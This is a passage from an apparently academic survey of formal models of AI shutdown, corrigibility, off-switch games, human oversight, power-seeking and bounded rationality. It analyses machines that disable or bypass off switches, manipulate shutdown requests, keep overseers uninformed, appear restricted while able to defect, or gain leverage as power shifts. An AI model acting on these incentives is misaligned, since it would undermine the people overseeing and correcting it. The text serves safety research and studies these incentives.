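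A path-specific objective scores an action as if the delicate variable behaved as it would under a default action, while the rest of the world responds to the real action. For our machine, suppose the switch is the delicate variable and leaving it alone is the default action. Leaving the switch alone scores 0.8, and disabling it scores 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75, because the score is calculated as if the switch still worked. The diagram that the machine optimises has no path from its decision to the switch.

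Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, whom the agent can push into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. The path-specific agent scores the short way as if the person were still standing there, so it goes the long way. If the person is already in the river for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short way.

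That lower reward is intended, but the approach has other drawbacks. To score an action over several steps, the designers have to combine what the action does to the rest of the world with how the delicate variable would have changed without it. Experiments alone can't determine this score beyond one-step effects, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. They also have to choose a default, which could be a policy they trust, a forecast of how the delicate variable normally changes, or its present value.

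The agent can still affect the delicate variable by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific training on a simulated article recommender, with readers' preferences as the delicate variable. The simulated readers grow more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific training slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy, but some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is enough only if unintended influence is unlikely to do harm.

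This condition is serious for a shutdown switch. A machine with a path-specific objective, like one with utility indifference, would still sell the switch's wire for a small gain. Carey, Langlois and colleagues also warn that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it.

### From missing incentives to human control

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, therefore define control by what happens when people use it, instead of by what the machine wants. Their diagram has two decisions:

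first decision → person's request → second decision → shutdown → person's utility.

The machine might influence the request through its first decision and disobey it through the second. The utility is now the person's, with 0 as a neutral level. A policy is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: the machine is certain to shut down if it receives a request, including in situations where the person would not in fact have made one.
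- Vigilance: the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the machine continue is worse in expectation than stopping it.
- Caution: shutting the machine down in every case would leave the person's expected utility at 0 or above.

Together, vigilance, obedience and caution guarantee that the person doesn't lose on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks the machine to stop, and an obedient machine does. The result is at least as good as always stopping, which caution ensures has an average utility of 0 or higher. Without caution, a machine could make itself indispensable. Suppose it takes over a hospital's ventilators, so that people's utility is −5 if they switch it off and −4 if they let it continue. They would be right not to ask it to stop, and it would keep running while they lose 4.

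Carey and Everitt compare this with shutdown alignment, which requires the machine to stop whenever it should, whether or not it listens to the person. They describe a chatbot that manipulates its user into making the wrong request and then does the opposite. The user gets the right result, but if they came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot's policy would give an expected utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutting down. A machine that neither manipulates nor disobeys meets both conditions. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when the person would do at least as well as under shutdown after any change in their values and behaviour that leaves them vigilant.

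The definition doesn't assume that the machine maximises utility, so, unlike an instrumental control incentive, it applies to agents with preferential gaps or no stable goal. It is weaker in one respect than Soares and colleagues' informal notion of corrigibility, because it allows a machine that cures cancer to also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, provided that they still benefit on balance.

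This diagram also shows the difference between two ways of removing the incentive to influence the request. Utility indifference makes the machine plan its first decision as if no request will come. Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, adds the machine's scores in two worlds, one where someone forces the request to occur and one where someone prevents it. Suppose building a helper that never shuts down raises the value of the task from 10 to 11, and failing to shut down on request lowers the score by 5. A machine with utility indifference compares 11 with 10 and builds the helper, while one with causal indifference compares 11 − 5 = 6 with 10 and doesn't.

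Neither method gives the machine a reason to tell people what they need to know, so Carey and Everitt have to assume vigilance in their theorems about both. Their own algorithm imposes obedience, vigilance and caution as constraints on the task. But checking vigilance and caution exactly requires the person's true utility function, and designers who had that could tell the machine to maximise it instead. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the person or favouring actions with small, reversible effects.

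### When the person decides too

In all these diagrams, the person follows a fixed rule of behaviour. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduces causal games, in which each agent has its own decision and utility nodes. It also adds nodes for the agents' decision rules, and arrows showing which rules depend on which. These arrows can form loops, since the best way to supervise a machine may depend on how it behaves, and its best behaviour may depend on how it is supervised.

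Suppose an engineer bolts a cover over the switch so that the machine can't disable it. In the single-agent diagram, the person still uses the switch with probability 0.2. In a causal game, a person who knows about the cover might wait for clearer signs of trouble before using the switch, and the machine might then take more risks. Hammond and colleagues can also model changes that the agents don't adapt to, so their framework can represent both a secret cover and one that everybody knows about.

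To predict the effect, the modeller must also say how the agents choose, for example by each playing a best response to the other. A game can have several equilibria, so Hammond and colleagues ask whether a change would benefit an agent in every one. The cover might help the person in one equilibrium and harm them in another, even if every arrow and number in the model is correct.

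## Shutdown and power in games between humans and machines

People usually have a reason for switching a machine off, so a machine whose goal is to satisfy their preferences can learn from their decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to argue that a machine that is uncertain about people's preferences will not disable its off switch.

### What the machine learns by waiting

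In the off-switch game, the machine tries to maximise a person's utility, but it doesn't know the utility U of the action it is considering. It can act at once and bypass the switch, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person, who knows U, either allows the action or switches the machine off.

The game is a simple case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out someone's goal from their behaviour. In CIRL, a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's reward, which only the person knows at first. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) use the broader term "assistance games" for versions in which each player may see only part of the world.

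Suppose U is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected utility of 6 − 4 = 2. If the machine waits, a rational person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about the value of information, which I. J. Good proved in 1967. If *s* is a signal the agent might receive and *f* is one of its options, then

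Σ p(*s*) × max E[*f* | *s*] ≥ max E[*f*],

where the sum runs over the signals and each maximum runs over the options. The left side is the value of choosing after the signal, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The agent could always ignore the signal and take the option that looks best now, which on average would give it the right side. Choosing the best option after each signal does at least as well.

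In the off-switch game, the signal is the person's response, which reveals whether U is positive. A rational person also makes the choice the machine would make if it knew this. Waiting is therefore worth the left side, and its advantage over the machine's next best option is

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}.

The first term is the gain over switching itself off, and the second is the gain over acting at once. In the example these are 6 and 4, so Δ is 4. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

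The result depends on modelling the person as choosing whether to switch the machine off. If the switch were triggered at random with probability 0.2, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and the machine would act at once. In the single-agent shutdown theorems, the machine learns nothing about its goal from the button. The off-switch game instead models Thorstad's suggestion that a shutdown request can change what a machine believes about the value of continuing.

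### People who make mistakes

If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 × (1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*. This falls to 2, the value of acting at once, when *e* is 0.4.

The threshold depends on how confident the machine is that the action is good. If gains and losses are the same size and the machine assigns probability *p* ≥ 0.5 to the action being good, it stops deferring when the person's error rate *e* exceeds 1 − *p*, the chance that the machine's own best guess is wrong. A machine that is 99 per cent sure stops deferring to anyone who errs more than 1 per cent of the time. The incentive to defer therefore shrinks as the machine learns what people want.

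Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine shouldn't always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. In their model of human error, the person allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), so mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. The person almost never errs when β is near 0 and chooses almost at random when β is very large. They also assume that the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution.

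Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop both assumptions. They represent a fallible person as a rational player who is randomly assigned either the true utility function or its exact opposite. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that it is unrealistic to model people as minimising their own utility. For a single yes-or-no decision, though, the probability of being assigned the opposite function is just the probability that the person chooses wrongly.

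The machine's best choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and how often the person is right in each case. Suppose the person wrongly stops a good action with probability *a* and wrongly allows a bad one with probability *b*. In the example, waiting is worth 6(1 − *a*) − 4*b*. (The theorem as printed has the wrong probability in the loss term, but its proof uses the right one.)

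If the person carelessly allows everything, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting, so the machine has no reason to bypass them. If the person stops every bad action but also 70 per cent of the good ones, waiting is worth only 1.8. The machine then acts without asking, so an overcautious supervisor can lose control of it.

According to Garber and colleagues, Freedman and Gleave (2022) showed that the main results also hold only if asking for human feedback doesn't reduce the payoff. In the original example, with a rational person, the machine stops asking once a question reduces the payoff by more than 4.

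### Listening without obeying

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that even a small chance of a misleading answer can lead a machine to act without asking. An assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks her utility from the booking is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and deferring to a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking once ε is above about 1.2 per cent. The answer could mislead because of a bad connection, or because Alice is lying or deceiving herself.

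This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because deferring is different from learning. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and then decide for himself, hearing it would never make him worse off. But at an error rate of 2 per cent, he would book regardless of her answer. The theorem gives him a reason to listen to Alice, but he would obey her only if her answers were reliable enough.

At that error rate, deferring lowers Rob's utility by only about 0.3 units, so a small penalty for bypassing Alice would make him defer again. However, designers would have to set the penalty without knowing how much might be at stake. Neth gives the example of a machine that is confident in a plan that would stop climate change but permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine has strange initial beliefs about people's preferences, it may dismiss their objections as misleading signals. The off-switch game was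 supposed to spare designers from specifying the right goal, but they would have to specify the right initial beliefs instead.

Neth also questions whether advanced machines will value information. Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its probabilities correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and a machine that understands its own workings should allow for a fault. Neth argues that a chance of a fault, however small, makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation.

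Some cautious decision rules also lead agents to avoid information. Suppose a machine judges each option by its lowest expected utility across all the probabilities it considers reasonable. It gives its action a 0.6 probability of being good, but knows only that the person is right somewhere between 30 and 100 per cent of the time. The person may usually be wrong when they say yes, and may be perfectly reliable when they say no, so in the worst case the action is more likely bad than good after either answer. The machine would then switch itself off, for a utility of 0, whereas acting now is worth 2, so it prefers not to hear the answer. It also won't hand over the decision, which is worth −1 in the worst case. An expected-utility maximiser that put the person's average reliability at 65 per cent would value deferring at 2.5, and would defer.

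Designers might well want machines to be cautious when they don't know the probabilities, but this example shows that this caution can remove a machine's reason to defer.

### A mistake in the reward function

In all these cases, the machine represents the person's possible goals correctly, but *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies a machine that may have a programming error. The machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The value of θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the person knows which it is. In 10 per cent of cases, a sign error makes the machine value the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

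The faulty machine assigns the risky action a value of at least 2 for every θ, so nothing the person says can change its choice, even though an order to shut down gives it information about θ. In 5 per cent of cases, the machine is faulty and θ = 1, and each of these cases has a loss of 50. Together they lower the average result by 2.5, which makes it negative even if everything else goes as well as possible.

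A shutdown command that the machine must obey works better here. The person can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it does something else, which yields an average of 0.9. This protection fails if the faulty machine can avoid situations where the person can give the command. Neither a large bonus for shutting down nor utility indifference reliably restores it, for the same reasons as in the single-agent models.

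Carey concludes that designers should try to make shutdown depend on one small, verified component rather than on the accuracy of a whole model of human values. This is a strong argument for a backup, because the off-switch theorem covers machines that are uncertain about the person's goal, but people also need a switch for machines whose mistakes lie outside the possibilities they consider.

### When each side knows something different

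Garber and colleagues keep the shared goal, the rational person and the free questions, but let each player have private information. In their File Deletion Game, the person knows which version of an operating system the computer runs, and the machine knows whether some code suits old or new versions. All four combinations are equally likely, and these are the payoffs from running the code:

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
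|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the machine always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. They refuse on version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and agree on version 2.0, where the average is 2. The overall average is 1. If the machine instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the person can infer from being asked that the code is modern. They respond to each version as before, but the overall average rises to 1.75, which is higher than for any other pair of strategies.

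This machine sometimes bypasses a rational person in that person's interest, but from the outside it may be hard to distinguish from a machine that bypasses people for its own reasons.

Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always defer without making the players worse off if the person's information already covers everything relevant that the machine knows. This explains the original result. If the machine's information covers everything the person knows, the machine never needs to defer. The original assumption fails for machines that know more than people, which are the main concern about shutdown.

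Giving the person more information can also reduce deference. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the machine always asks when the person sees only the first digit of the version number. When the person sees the full number, the best strategy is for the machine to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. In the original game, if the machine could tell the person which code it had, the person could make every decision and the average payoff would be 2. But more limited communication can reduce deference. Garber and colleagues construct games in which one additional message changes the machine from always asking to hardly ever asking.

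In these games, more information never lowers the best achievable payoff. It can do so if the person ignores what the machine's question reveals. Suppose a machine knows whether a parcel will travel by road or by sea, and the person knows something about its destination. The six cases are equally likely, and sending the parcel has these payoffs:

| Destination | By road | By sea |
|---|---|---|
| Rome | 1 | 3 |
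| Oslo | −5 | 3 |
| Lima | −5 | −5 |

A person who knows only whether the parcel is going to Europe approves European deliveries, which are worth 0.5 on average, and refuses the rest. The machine asks about parcels going by sea and cancels those going by road, for an overall average of 1. If the person learns the exact city, they refuse Oslo because its average is −1. They don't realise that the machine gains most from asking about Oslo when the parcel is going by sea. The machine can then average at most 2/3, so it has a reason to keep the person from learning the city.

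Garber and colleagues prove that such cases exist and compare them to work on machines that tamper with what people can observe. Even a machine that has exactly the same goals as the person can therefore have an incentive to violate the part of corrigibility that rules out manipulation.

### Two machines, or a person who can't choose

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) adds a second machine. Each machine can choose one of two actions or let the person choose for it. The paper calls a game corrigible if its only equilibrium is for both machines to let the person choose.

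With one machine, more human error always makes deferring less attractive. With two, a machine's best choice also depends on what the other will do. Dable-Heath and colleagues study machines that don't know which of two games they are playing. In one, each machine has a best action whatever the other does. In the other, as in rock-paper-scissors, each machine's best action depends on the other's, and no pair of fixed actions is stable. For some beliefs about which game it is, a machine becomes more willing to defer as the person becomes less rational. The person follows a fixed rule throughout, so the effect doesn't come from the person acting strategically.

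Benavoli and colleagues study the case where the person's preferences are incomplete. They treat assistance as a signalling game, in which one player sends a message about its private information. Here the person sends a set of preferences, and the machine learns the person's utilities from them. They prove that if the person is boundedly rational, the machine will stay under supervision only if it models its own uncertainty about those utilities.

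Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Someone who can't compare the answers still has to pick one, and may pick the other next time. A machine that assumes complete preferences would treat this inconsistency as error. If it modeled such choices as coin tosses, it would estimate *e* at 0.5 and stop deferring in the original example, although the person had made no mistake. Letting people say they can't compare the answers would avoid this.

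Benavoli and colleagues make the value of being off depend on whether the person has asked for shutdown, and they give obedience absolute priority over the task. This priority is truly lexicographic, unlike Nayebi's weighted sum, so it violates continuity.

### Learning when to ask

The off-switch game has a single round, whereas in Overman and Bayati's *The Oversight Game* (2025) a machine and a person interact repeatedly. At each step, the machine either acts or asks, while the person either trusts it or oversees it. The person can change the action or shut the machine down only if the machine asks and the person oversees in the same step.

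Their main theorem is that, under two assumptions, if the machine gains by acting instead of asking in some state, the person doesn't lose. The first assumption is that the game is a Markov potential game, which means that each player's value is the sum of a shared quantity and a private term that the player's own strategy can't affect. So if the machine gains by asking less, the shared quantity must have risen. The second assumption is that the person's private term doesn't fall when the machine asks less, so the person's value, which includes the same shared quantity, can't fall.

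The easiest way to meet both assumptions is to give the players the same reward, but then the theorem is trivial, because anything that benefits one player benefits the other. Overman and Bayati treat the assumptions as requirements for designers to meet. They also prove a weaker result for players whose interests differ slightly. If each player's private reward stays between −κ and κ at each step and the discount rate is γ, the person can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, this limit is 40, close to the penalty of 50 for a safety violation in their gridworld test.

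In that test, Overman and Bayati trained a machine to cross a world and then added lava to it. The person could recognise danger but could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. After training with a shared reward, the machine asked for help near the lava, and the violation rate fell from about 15 per cent to zero. Overman and Bayati also trained two 30-billion-parameter language models, one playing the person, on tasks involving tools such as email and smart locks. The models learned to coordinate oversight at risky steps. Because both models received the same reward, the experiment tests whether they can learn when oversight is useful, but not whether a machine would accept oversight that conflicts with its own goal.

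*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) considers a learner, the child, that has its own reward and can switch off its supervisor, the mother, to stop her interrupting its rewards. In the training environment, the child does so if the reward for serving her requests is less than about 82 per cent of its own reward. To prevent this, the reward for serving her would have to grow with whatever else the child could earn.

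### When fewer options are better

Once the players' goals differ, having more options can leave a machine worse off. Suppose a person decides whether to trust a machine with a task, and a trusted machine then decides whether to cooperate or defect:

| Choices | Person's payoff | Machine's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The person refuses | 0 | 0 |
| The person trusts, the machine cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| The person trusts, the machine defects | −1 | 3 |

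A trusted machine would defect, since it gets 3 by defecting and 2 otherwise. The person can predict this and refuses to trust it, so both get 0. If engineers remove the machine's ability to defect, the person trusts it and both get 2.

In Tarsney's decision trees, an agent never does worse with a larger set of lotteries, because nobody else responds to what it can do. In a game between a person and a machine, the person does respond, so extra options can leave the machine worse off. The machine therefore has a reason to accept a restriction on itself, such as an off switch that it can't disable.

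That reason disappears if the person can't see the restriction. Suppose the person knows only that a fraction *q* of machines can't defect. The person's expected payoff from trusting is 2*q* − (1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 1, so the person trusts the machine if *q* is above 1/3. A machine that can defect then gets 3, while one that can't gets 2, so a machine does best if it looks restricted but can still defect. Restrictions are also worth less to a machine that doesn't need the person's trust. If the person can't refuse, being able to defect raises the machine's payoff from 2 to 3 here too.

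Instrumental convergence therefore holds in games only in a modified form. More power helps an agent if others can't see it or can't respond to it, but it can hurt an agent that depends on their cooperation.

### When one side's power costs the other

Tarsney left open the question of when gaining power means taking it from someone else. Stavrianos and Turner give a partial answer in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021). They define a player's POWER as the highest payoff the player could expect given the other players' strategies, averaged over the goals the player might have.

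In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same total. Stavrianos and Turner prove that the players' POWER adds up to at least that total, and equals it if and only if they are in equilibrium. For example, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins 1 from the other if the sides match, and loses 1 if they don't. If both always show heads, either could win by choosing the right response, so each has a POWER of 1 and the sum is 2. If both choose at random, neither can expect to gain by changing strategy, so the sum is 0. Each player gains power from the other's mistakes, so power becomes scarcer as the players improve.

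In the trust game, by contrast, the total payoff depends on what the players do. In equilibrium, the person refuses, the machine is ready to defect, and each has a POWER of 0. If engineers remove the option to defect, each has a POWER of 2, so both players gain power in this sense even though the machine has lost an option. *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, a follow-up to Stavrianos and Turner's post, treats constant-sum games and games with identical payoffs as two extremes, and conjectures that power becomes scarcer as players' goals diverge. The theorem itself covers only constant-sum games, and few situations involving people and machines are constant-sum.

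In *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022) train a simulated human to move around a maze, fix its behaviour, and then train a simulated AI that can adapt to it. The two agents' rewards are random and independent. Across the possible positions, the agents' POWER is negatively correlated, so positions that are good for one tend to be bad for the other. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

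The conflict occurs even when the agents can pass through each other, but this seems to depend on how the model defines goals. Each reward depends on both agents' positions, so whenever the AI moves, every reward available to the human changes. If each agent cared only about its own position and they could pass through each other, neither could affect the other, and the correlation over all pairs of positions would be zero. Unless there is an independent reason to give agents goals about each other's positions, the conflict in this version is an artefact of how goals are defined.

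Harris and Suo also test a version in which the agents can't share a cell. The restriction makes short-sighted agents less misaligned, since both do better by keeping apart. It makes far-sighted agents more misaligned, because the AI gains from being able to trap the human in a dead end. Harris and Suo describe their findings as existence proofs rather than a systematic study.

Bargaining models are used to study why two sides would fight over resources they could divide. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib have applied these models to humans and AI systems. Suppose humans and an AI want the same resources, worth 1 in total. Each side would have a 0.5 probability of winning them in a conflict, but would lose 0.1 by fighting, whatever the outcome. The AI expects 0.4 from fighting, so it would accept any larger share. The humans also expect 0.4, so they would concede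 any share below 0.6. Both sides would therefore prefer any division that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 to a conflict. Dividing the resources is zero-sum, but the decision whether to fight isn't, because fighting destroys 0.2.

A deal can still fail if the balance of power is going to shift. Suppose that the AI would win a later fight with probability 0.9, and that fighting would reduce each side's payoff by a tenth of the remaining resources. The AI could then demand at least 80 per cent of those resources, leaving people with at most 20 per cent. If a fraction *w* of the total value comes before the shift, people can expect at most *w* + 0.2(1 − *w*) from peace, even if the AI concedes everything until then. When *w* is below 0.25, this is less than the 0.4 they expect from fighting now. The AI would gain by promising to limit its later demands, but people have no reason to believe a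 promise it will be strong enough to break.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems legal rights to own property and make contracts, so that both sides have more to lose from ending cooperation. An off switch that the AI can't disable could have a similar effect by preventing a shift in the balance of power, but only if the switch still works once the AI is stronger.

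## Coherence for agents that learn

The preference theorems set a standard that no machine with limited computing power can meet. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is, so a coherent agent must be as sure of the digit as it is of 1 + 1 = 2, which is impossible for an agent that hasn't calculated the digit. Researchers have responded by proposing weaker standards that a limited agent can learn to meet, and by proving theorems about what an agent must have learned if it performs well.

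### Prices that no fast trader can exploit

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and each day the reasoner sets a price at which it will both buy and sell. A slow process publishes theorems, and traders place orders based on the prices. A trader is efficiently computable if it can work out its orders for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*.

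A trader exploits the reasoner if its net worth can grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the proof appears on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day never risks more than $5, and makes 50 cents on every share. Traders can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose a share in A costs 20 cents, a share in B costs 30 cents, and a published theorem implies that at least one of A and B is true. The pair then costs 50 cents and is worth at least $1.

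A logical inductor is a reasoner that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm merges a growing list of traders into a single firm, gives each trader a budget, and searches each day for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices always exist because the traders' orders must change continuously with the prices. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would work for the statement "the price of this statement is below 50 cents".

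### Coherent eventually

A logical inductor's prices obey the laws of probability in the limit. The inductor also learns many patterns long before they are proved. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* tends to $1, however long its proof is. If no fast method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their criterion as a weakening of the rule against Dutch books. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the work, calls the opponents "computable bookies". The criterion is considerably weaker because it doesn't count a finite loss as exploitation. A logical inductor can therefore set absurd prices for the first million days, whereas in the Dutch book theorem one set of inconsistent prices is enough for a sure loss.

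We can't calculate how long to wait either. If a computable function gave, for every theorem and margin of error, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1, we could use it to decide which statements are provable, which is impossible. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory puts no upper bounds on a limited reasoner's abilities and gives no useful estimates of the computation needed. We therefore can't use the criterion to predict anything about a particular machine on a particular day.

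Like the Dutch book theorem, it also constrains only beliefs, and it assumes that the reasoner buys and sells at the same price.

### Testing promises of reward

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) judges an agent only by the rewards it actually receives. The obvious alternative is to give a logical inductor a utility function and let it choose the action with the highest expected utility. The paper explains that counterfactuals make this difficult, since the agent would need sensible beliefs about what would happen if it took actions it isn't going to take.

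In each round, the agent chooses from a finite set of options, estimates its reward, and then receives a number between 0 and 1. It also considers a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is boundedly rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

1. In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than its rewards.
2. If a hypothesis goes on promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent goes on testing it, and the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

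Suppose the agent can choose between a sure reward of 0.4 and a reward equal to a remote binary digit of π. One hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests of the hypothesis yield 0.5 on average, so it has no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis permanently. Its estimates must rise to at least 0.49, and its average reward must not fall below them. Further hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on force it to choose the digit almost every time.

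Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The winner decides what the agent does, pays its bid and collects the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. A small allowance lets them bid again later. The resulting agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests.

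If the agent can identify an option whose reward is always at least some amount, its average reward will eventually be at least that amount. Oesterheld and colleagues interpret this as protection against schemes for extracting money. This result is closer to the coherence argument than logical induction is, because it is about choices. But it assumes that rewards come from outside as numbers, so the agent starts with a complete scale of value, like the farmer in the complete class theorem. The framework can't represent a preferential gap, so it can't show that agents with gaps lose anything.

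The agent also considers only the present round. Suppose that every other day a machine chooses whether to disable its off switch. If it leaves the switch alone, it earns 0.8 that day and nothing the next, because someone turns it off. If it disables the switch, it earns 0.75 that day and 0.8 the next. If the machine can tell what each option earns that day, the criterion requires it to learn to leave the switch alone, even though this averages 0.4 a day and disabling the switch averages 0.775. For a machine trained on long-run results, the reassuring conclusion that it learns to leave the switch alone would be an artefact of judging each round separately.

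### A causal model from robust decisions

Other theorems start from good performance and infer what the agent has learned. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the "good regulator" theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) shows only that some optimal controller responds to each state in a fixed way, and the response could be the same in every state. People often cite the theorem for the stronger claim that anything able to control a system must be a model of it.

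Richens and Everitt prove a stronger result about an agent that makes one decision. We know the agent's utility function, and its decision doesn't affect any other variable that its utility depends on. Someone then changes the environment, perhaps by fixing a variable or adding noise to one, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent must do well after every such change without retraining. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment, and the doctor has to assess their risks without trial and error.

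In almost all such problems, an optimal agent's policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect utility. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as one where a variable changes how widely utility varies but never its average. If the agent's regret is at most δ, its policies determine an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small.

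Richens and Everitt extract the model by looking for the point at which the agent's decision flips. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction does much the same with the cup of cocoa, but it infers utilities from known probabilities, while Richens and Everitt infer probabilities from known utilities.

Suppose a machine earns 1 for varnishing a violin in dry air or for waiting in damp air, and 0 otherwise, and it can't measure the air. If we leave the air alone, it is dry with an unknown probability *q*. We leave it alone with probability *r* and make it damp otherwise. Varnishing is then worth *rq* and waiting is worth 1 − *rq*, so as we raise *r*, an optimal machine changes from waiting to varnishing when *rq* reaches 0.5. If it changes at *r* = 0.625, *q* is 0.8. We can repeat the measurement with a heater on, and if the machine changes at a different *r*, the heater affects the air. A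 machine with a regret of up to 0.02 might change at any *r* between 0.6125 and 0.6375, so our estimate of *q* could be from about 0.784 to 0.816.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any utility function over the same variables. The causal model an agent has to learn for one goal would therefore serve any other goal over those variables.

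Their theorem excludes MDPs, where actions change the environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended it to sequences of decisions that affect the environment.

### A world model from many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The environment is an MDP without rewards. It has finitely many states, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, such as reaching the workshop and then stringing a violin, or a choice between several such sequences. Given a goal, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible policy.

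If this holds for all goals of up to *n* sub-goals, with *n* above 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.8 and δ is 0.2, the error is at most about 0.063 when *n* is 101 and about 0.032 when *n* is 401. For an agent that succeeds only a fifth as often as the best policy, *n* must be 1,601 to give the 0.032 bound. Agents that can manage very long goals must therefore have learned an accurate model, even if they usually fail. They may still know little about rare transitions, because a small absolute error can be a large fraction of a small probability.

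The extraction procedure works like a series of bets. To find the chance that tightening a string succeeds, we give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can tighten strings 100 times with at most *r* successes, or 100 times with more than *r*. It can't influence the number of successes, so it does best to pick the more likely result, and its actions show which one it has picked. As we raise *r* from zero, a near-optimal agent switches from "more than *r*" to "at most *r*" near the median number of successes. If it switches at about 80, P is about 0.8.

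The theorem doesn't cover agents that are competent only at one-step goals. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. It chooses glue over nails whether their chances of success are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.51 and 0.49. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind reveals nothing about the value of any single transition probability. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) also finds that one-step goals don't require an accurate model, and extends the positive results to agents that randomise or do well only on average.

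Varying an agent's goal reveals less about what it knows than varying its environment. If a thermometer and the temperature always change together, an agent can pursue any goal in that world without knowing which causes the other. It needs that knowledge when someone starts tampering with the thermometer.

Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals of every length, which violates the theorem's main assumption. The average error of the extracted models still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

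### In what sense the agent contains a model

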